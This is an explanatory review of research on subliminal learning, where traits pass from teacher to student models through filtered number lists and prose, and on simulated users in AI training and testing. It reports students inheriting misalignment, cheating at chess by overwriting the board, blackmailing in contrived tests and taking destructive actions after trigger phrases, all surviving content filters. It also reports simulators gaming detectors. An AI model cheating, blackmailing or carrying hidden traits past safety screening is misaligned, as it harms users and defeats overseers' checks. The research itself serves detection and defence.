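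OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice and allowed mentions of creatures only when they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

OpenAI measured where the words occurred, which answers the reward favored, and how mentions grew with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also found the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but didn't publish how many examples contained them. The claim that these examples caused GPT-5.5's habit is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them to see whether it still mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 could also have learned the habit directly from the reward, if the reward was still in use. There is better evidence that the habit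 spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. That spread doesn't require reusing data, because reinforcement learning under one prompt changes the same parameters that produce answers under every other prompt.

### A taste for owls in lists of numbers

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin". In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) studied traits that leave no such word in the data. *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

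In the main experiment, the team gave a model a system prompt that gave it a strong preference for owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers. They then asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was.

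The students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Training on lists of numbers therefore doesn't produce the preference by itself. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports an increase of 48 percentage points over the baseline for owls.

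Teachers also passed on harmful behavior in this way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, as models can after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. The same thing happened when the teacher wrote out reasoning for math problems and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

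Cloud and colleagues checked by hand and with language models for traces of the traits that the filter might have missed, but neither method found them reliably. Tests with a different student model gave better evidence that the filter had not missed something. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had expressed a love of owls in some general code, Qwen should have been able to learn it too. The only different models that influenced each other were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think both came from the same partly trained model.

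### Why a shared starting point matters

Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter a little to reduce the error. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough step of training on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student toward the teacher.

A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training then changes them by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One training step of size η toward the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

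$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product δ·Δ is positive when the student's change points in the same general direction as the teacher's. It equals a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's output for that input.

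A toy model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows how training on numbers can change a model's liking for owls. Suppose the model's liking for owls is *u* + *v*, its tendency to write "285" is *u*, and both parameters start at zero. Training a teacher to like owls raises both parameters equally, say to 0.5, so its liking for owls becomes 1 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write "285" becomes 0.5. A student trained to copy only the teacher's tendency to write "285" raises *u* to 0.5, which also raises its liking for owls to 0.5. If the student had a different structure, with a liking for owls of *v* − *u*, the same training would make it like owls less.

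The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes many. It also shows only that the student's parameters move toward the teacher's, which doesn't guarantee a visible change in behavior. It doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher and student had identical parameters at the start and differed only in the teacher's system prompt.

### One direction inside the model

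*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how hidden traits pass between models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior in a particular way. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one such vector.

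They estimated the vector by comparing the teacher's activations with and without the prompt. When they removed the vector while the prompted teacher wrote numbers, the student learned almost nothing about the trait. When they added the vector without the prompt, the student learned it. Training also shifted the student's own activations in a closely aligned direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. Adding a fixed vector is much like changing a parameter, so the gradient argument plausibly extends to a teacher that differs only in its prompt.

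This account also predicts which traits students will pick up. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when the researchers added it directly, the more the students picked up the preference (a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and the students did not pick up those preferences. The account also explains why the teacher and student need to share a base model, since different models represent the same concept in different directions.

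### Which training settings allow it

Most open experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can use to change each part of the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty one.

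*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later overturned the claim about LoRA. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest adapters. With the rate tuned for each rank, the smallest adapters showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

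The number of different examples mattered more than the amount of training. Students that trained on the same 10,000 lists 40 times memorized them, but those with larger adapters still showed less of the preference than students that trained on 25,800 lists twice. Some of these runs used a public dataset sampled with shared random seeds, the practice that Liu and Han warned about, but fresh data led to similar conclusions.

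Feng, Springer and colleagues suggest that a small adapter or a large dataset makes it harder for a model to memorize individual examples, which favors a simpler solution, in this case the teacher's preference. They found the same pattern with penalties that keep a model close to its original parameters. Such limits increased side effects here, the opposite of what developers might expect. A test on a small sample of generated data could miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on.

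### Transfer between different models

A shared base model greatly helps a trait pass from teacher to student, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia family, which come in versions with different starting parameters or a different order of training data. In each comparison, they counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

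| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These counts are all far higher than chance would produce, but the gains between different models are usually tiny. The strongest transfer between Pythia models also often came after long training that had damaged the student's language. Cloud and colleagues' finding therefore holds as a rule about how much of a trait transfers. A student with a different base model from its teacher's may pick up a little of the trait, but rarely much.

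Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies carry part of the signal. They replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, with each number as likely to be drawn as it was to begin one of the teacher's lists. This destroyed any pattern in the order, but the lists kept 40% to 92% of their effect in Pythia models. In OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must come from something other than these frequencies.

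Ordinary prose gives a trait more ways to pass between model families. In an effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a strong preference for the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove all references to the country. Student models from other families still pick up the preference when trained on the filtered answers. But some of the content may have survived the filters. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the meaning of such answers with that of clean ones and often identified the hidden topic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the answers and 0.46 when they didn't.

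Gisler and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the teacher could only rephrase. A GPT-4.1 nano model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and a second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining paraphrases, chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, and they didn't test students from other model families.

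### Skills and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complicated than a favorite animal, always with a teacher and student from the same base model.

In one test, a teacher model learned to count letters in a list of words and then answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44%, and a version with different adapter settings reached 60%. Answers from an ordinary copy of the model produced no gain. In another test, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on numbers the teacher generated, the student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

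The most worrying test used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a teacher model to cheat and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of the control teachers.

Some of these results required more than the teacher's text. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the one token it picks. In another test, a student trained on these probabilities partly learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, while a student trained on ordinary text learned only the answer format. Developers who run their own teacher can use these probabilities, but scraped web pages don't include them.

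Conditional behavior also transfers less reliably than the French example suggests. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher model learned to take destructive actions mainly after a trigger phrase, but the dependence on that phrase did not pass to its students.

### Ten generations of copying

These experiments all stop after one student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) continued the owl experiment for ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers its predecessor generated.

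The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The rate was 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first step, it fell by about a tenth of its value per generation. The researchers chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

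The owl trait faded while mentions of goblins increased, probably because nothing in the owl experiment rewarded the trait, whereas OpenAI's training kept favoring creature words. Copying alone tends to weaken a trait, but a reward can restore or strengthen it in every round.

Models could also carry the owl trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. A developer who tested them only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

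### What filtering by content can remove

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found a related problem in more realistic training data. It investigates why the company's Gemini models sometimes deny that the year is 2026, and why they resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. The fine-tuned model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly didn't when it was trained on the dataset's original answers, which other companies' models had written.

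The team then picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Deleting them had almost no effect on the student's confusion about dates, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's eliminated the confusion. Deleting and replacing answers to 540 roleplay prompts had the same results for blackmail. The researchers think that when they delete examples of a behavior, the student still learns it from related behavior in the teacher's other answers. They think replacement works because it shows the student what to do instead.

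They doubt that subliminal learning is the cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. That difference doesn't rule it out completely, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer between different models, but the transfer was usually weak.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found much the same with openly available models. Google's Gemma 4 blackmails in nearly every run of the test. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts had these effects:

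| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No training on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| The 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The 844 roleplay prompts answered by another model | 8.7% |

Sometimes a filter finds almost no examples to remove, but the student still picks up the teacher's habit. Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state censorship. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive. Trained without those 4, the student still denied about 35% of documented facts on censored subjects, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China, with honest answers from another model, lowered the rate to about 5%.

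Using an AI model as the filter doesn't solve the problem. In the study of destructive agents, a model that audited the training data removed 1 of 1,200 examples, and the students did not become less destructive. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

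A content filter can remove a habit with a visible marker, such as the word "goblin", once someone has noticed it. It works poorly against traits that nobody is looking for or that depend on patterns across thousands of harmless answers. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, but this is rarely possible for scraped text.

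Scraped text has the advantage of mixing the output of many models with human writing. When the Google DeepMind team replaced a random share of Gemini's answers with Olmo's, confusion about dates fell steadily as Gemini's share shrank. But a fairly small share of Gemini's answers was still enough to produce blackmail.

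## How simulated users are built and how they differ from people

In fine-tuning, a model copies its teacher's text, whereas an assistant trained with a simulated user adjusts to how that user reacts. Developers use models as simulated users because reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could practically hold with an unfinished assistant. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, warn that training will exploit anything unrealistic about the simulated user. For example, if an odd phrasing makes the simulated user cooperate where a person wouldn't, an assistant with enough training will find that phrasing.

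### Ways to build a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to play a person. One prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) contains a goal and the conversation so far, with instructions to write only the next message, or a fixed keyword once the model has met the goal.

Longer prompts add a persona. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" for a conversation about managing diabetes. A persona in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and puts in little effort. A developer can also include a real person's first message in the prompt, which makes the opening realistic, but the model still generates every reply to the assistant.

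Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) instead trained a model on the human side of real chats. They took 384,336 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize each person's overall goal. They trained on about 90% of the conversations. The model learned to predict the person's next message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation after the last answer. The summaries left out details because a model given a complete description of the task tends to repeat it.

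The resulting model, UserLM-8b, predicted people's messages in a separate collection much better than prompted assistants did, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 20.8 for the best assistant. The wording of its opening messages was also about as varied as people's, scoring 94.6% on a measure of variety, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

Predicting a person's exact message is a narrow target, since the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward a model for replies that could pass for the person's own, a method they call Turing-RL. A judge model sees the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

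$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A tie (*s* = 4) earns 0.5, and no reply can earn more than 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because models in early experiments learned to seem more human to the judge than people do.

Next, 360 people tried to pick the real reply from pairs of one real and one generated reply. In chats, they chose the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the same model before reinforcement learning. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the 57% suggests that the model's chat replies fit people's idea of a human better than real replies did. The test covered only single replies, which are easier to imitate than a whole conversation.

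Over a whole conversation, a simulated user also has to stick to its task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with a model fine-tuned in the same way as UserLM-8b and rewarded it for staying on task and sounding natural. One model checked how much of the task the simulated user had conveyed, and a small detector judged whether its messages looked real. With a fixed detector, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to get top scores by writing fewer, longer messages, so the team retrained the detector every 25 steps.

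The final model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the task, end properly and look natural. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to play the user, looked natural in only 10.2% of conversations. The naturalness test is lenient because a conversation needs to fool only one of three detectors.

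*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest between simulator and detector at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot. The researchers had up to 160,000 real sessions to train on. After three rounds, the detector's accuracy had dropped from nearly perfect to near chance. The chatbot's failure rates with simulated users correlated strongly with its failure rates with real ones.

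Some simulated users also rate the assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained Google's Gemma 3 models to write a private evaluation, including a thought and a score from 1 to 5, before each message. In one example, the simulated user wants a Firefox interface for a web app, and the assistant replies that it has no access to interfaces. The simulated user privately gives this a 2 and writes only "try something different". After the next attempt fails, it pastes in the error message without comment. WildChat doesn't record what people were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed at their evaluations, and the simulators learned to imitate those guesses.

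To compare the methods, return to the baker with the dense sourdough loaf. These invented messages illustrate the style that each method tends to produce:

| Method | Opening message | Reply to the assistant's list of five causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a goal | "Hi! My sourdough loaf came out dense. Could you help me understand why?" | "Thank you, that's really helpful! I'll try a longer rise." |
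| Prompt with a persona, a hurried beginner | "Hey, I'm new to baking and in a bit of a rush. Why is my bread so dense?" | "Got it, thanks! Which one should I try first?" |
| Prompt with a real first message | "sourdough dense AGAIN" | "Thanks for the detailed list! I think it might be my starter." |
| Fine-tuning on human messages | "why is my sourdough dense" | "starter is fine" |
| Reinforcement learning to pass as a particular person | "sourdough came out like a brick" | "did all that already. same brick" |

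### What developers report

The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes using simulated users to generate fine-tuning data for an AI agent that runs on a user's own device. Each simulated user was an invented persona with mock tools, such as email and a calendar, and relationships to other personas. The system simulated both the user's messages and the tools' responses. Because the agent learns to imitate these conversations, simulated users can enter the data loop as well as the feedback loop.

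Researchers also use simulated users to collect an agent's practice runs. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an agent attempted 178 customer-service tasks six times each. To add variety, GPT-4.1 simulated the customer in half of the attempts and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in the other half. Slingshot AI's researchers named reinforcement learning as a future use for their simulator.

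Simulated users are also common in testing, where the choice of model to play the user can change the result a lot. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open training recipe, reports that the agent GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 as the simulated user in all 12 combinations of agent and subject area. Changing the simulated user affected the agents' ranking less than their scores. Only a comparison with people could show which simulated customer was closer to a real one.

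### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. At the end, a program checks the database against the expected result. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent.

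They combined the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six parts:

- Communication style covers such things as message length, politeness and repetition.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals in each message, and how early.
- Clarification covers questions, pushback and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
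- Outcome calibration compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Evaluative alignment compares the model's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

Each of the first four parts is an average over several measured behaviors. If a behavior has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

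For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's contained a polite expression, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The other two parts are 100 minus the average gap in success rates or ratings, as a percentage.

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, with an index of 76.0. Comparing groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which is a practical ceiling.

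| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Evaluative alignment | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

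Communication style and ratings account for about two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall. However, the formula heavily penalizes small differences in rare behaviors. In a smaller test, 0.8% of people's messages asked for clarification and practically none of GPT-5-mini's did, a difference of less than one percentage point that still scores close to zero. The separate behaviors are therefore more informative than the total.

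### Longer, politer and quicker to give way

GPT-4o differed from people most in how rarely it wrote very short messages:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the agent asks for the customer's name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight messages to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o.

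Many simulated customers also disclose more than people do. UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that gets all the details at the start doesn't have to work out what is missing.

Simulated users also react differently from people to an agent's mistakes. In one airline task, the agent had trouble finding the right booking, and the human participant replied bluntly and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized, asked for help and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. This example illustrates the difference, but the statistics on error reactions are weaker evidence because Zhou and colleagues counted words of frustration and changes of approach in all messages, without checking whether the agent had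 just made a mistake.

Cooperative customers make the agent look better. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with all four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble with complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8b, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

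A simulated user can be harder for an assistant to work with without being more realistic. When UserLM-8b replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user in coding and math conversations, the assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues, who built UserLM-8b, consider the lower figure more realistic. But Gul and colleagues point out that an assistant can also fail because the simulated user left out part of the task.

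### Inflated ratings

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent in a survey. Zhou and colleagues had models rate the same conversations and looked most closely at GPT-5.1. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and overall performance by 18%. It was also more willing than people to use the agent again, and was slightly stricter only on task completion. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training the agent on mostly higher ratings than people gave.

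The automatic check can't replace people's ratings, because it doesn't measure how the service felt to the customer. Participants rated efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities nearly the same whether the program recorded a success or a failure. They also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, though they may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see every change in the company's database.

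Changing the simulated customers' instructions had mixed results. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The team tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist, but correcting several behaviors at once appears difficult.

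### Who is misrepresented most

The 451 participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent and had also played the simulated customer.

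Their calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
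| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

In this age group, simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Indian participants worst. The dialect gap was larger in the United States, where the study included older people. Across all ages, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The success rate was lowest, at 33.4%, for AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, though that group had only 22 people. The dialect difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

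Part of the calibration error is probably due to chance. The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and the hardest group contained tasks it had failed all five times. With US participants, it succeeded on 30.8% of those tasks. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of five failures in a row, so some of these tasks were likely easier than they looked. But chance would raise the error for every group of participants, so it doesn't explain why the error was so much higher for one dialect.

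Testing with only one kind of simulated customer, as is usual, hides such differences. It produces a single success rate, which can't be right for two groups whose real rates are 11 points apart.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to find out who had caused each failure. With people, the customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of cases and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Simulated customers follow their instructions more exactly, so an agent trained with them gets less practice with users who misunderstand or forget something.

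### A narrower range of behavior

A simulated user can match people on average and still miss much of their variety. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator the same goals. A language model then described how the user in each conversation made requests, gave feedback and so on. The team grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

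If *P* is the distribution of real users over the clusters, *Q* that of simulated users and *M* the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. As a baseline, the team also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

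| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were several times as far from real users as real users were from one another. A difference in assistants may have contributed to this gap, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model. People might have behaved differently with Qwen too, and the baseline doesn't account for this. UserLM-8b's lead on writing may be partly an artifact, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

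On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some difficult behavior, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. It failed to imitate users who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely wrote. In the Google study of simulated users that rate the assistant, Gemini labeled real users' messages from WildChat and found criticism in 14% of them and praise in just over 1%.

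Real users also keep changing their requests. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzes 16,000 real sessions with AI agents and reports that 75.9% had more than one user message. Users explicitly asked for corrections in 38.7% of these multi-message sessions.

Using several simulators helps only if they behave differently. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226, while pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the similar Gemma 4 31B gave a worse result than Gemma alone. Many of the 24 simulators behaved similarly, so testing an assistant with several of them may add little evidence beyond testing it with one.

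### Why a better assistant can be a worse simulated user

Developers train assistants to write complete, clear and helpful answers, and an assistant playing a user still writes that way. Naous and colleagues found that stronger assistants made worse simulated users. They also got better results training UserLM from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of a small Qwen model was closer to real users than its assistant version.

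Models also have trouble simulating people who know less than they do. Lin and Tomlin describe a model that plays a beginner in linear algebra but understands any explanation at once, and may even correct the teacher. Training a tutor with such a student doesn't reward it for explaining things well. Similarly, a model playing a patient volunteers every symptom in its prompt, while a real patient may leave out the important one. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable espresso machine because it will never have to use it.

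Still, more capable models are better at some parts of the role. Naous and colleagues at Google compared Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. When prompted to play users, the larger models were better at criticizing the assistant where real people had. But their writing was less like people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.51 as model size increased. After fine-tuning on human messages, the score instead rose with size, from 0.75 to 0.86. When only prompted, larger models may thus be better at predicting when a user would object, but not at wording the objection as a user would.

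The ranking of simulators also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users on coding, but in the customer-service study its index was only 61.7, compared with 74.7 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. HumanLM-opinion, a Stanford model trained to imitate people's opinions, did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding but came last of 31 in customer service. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how realistic it will be as a simulator, as is its performance in a different kind of conversation.

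### Misleading progress on synthetic replies

Real conversations are harder to obtain than generated ones, so developers may want to train simulated users on text from other models. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua of Stanford's HumanLM team, describes a month of trying this. They trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward, which measured how similar in meaning the model's reply was to the one in the data, rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones.

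To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of reply was to Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset. Replies from GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen's own, even though a different company built it. Real replies were less predictable and varied much more. When asked to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives, models gave much the same few reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Real users also mocked the post or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

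A simulator trained on generated replies can therefore earn a high reward by writing the way language models already do. If its developer also tests it on generated replies, the results will appear to confirm its progress. Generated replies lack the unusual ones people write, and unusual text is also the first to disappear when models train on text from earlier models.

A model may still be able to learn from real replies even though its reward on them stayed flat. Writing something similar to one person's actual comment is hard when many other comments would have been just as natural. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding similarity made replies closer in content to real ones, but people in chats found them no harder to tell from real ones. Wu and Khatua's team switched to real data. They suggest that a small amount of it could still serve as a starting point for generating more varied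 replies.

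## What assistants learn from simulated users

Researchers have recently begun to test whether the progress an assistant makes with simulated users carries over to real ones.

### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action and then faces a new situation. For an assistant, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply. The user's response determines what the assistant observes next, so the user is part of the environment.

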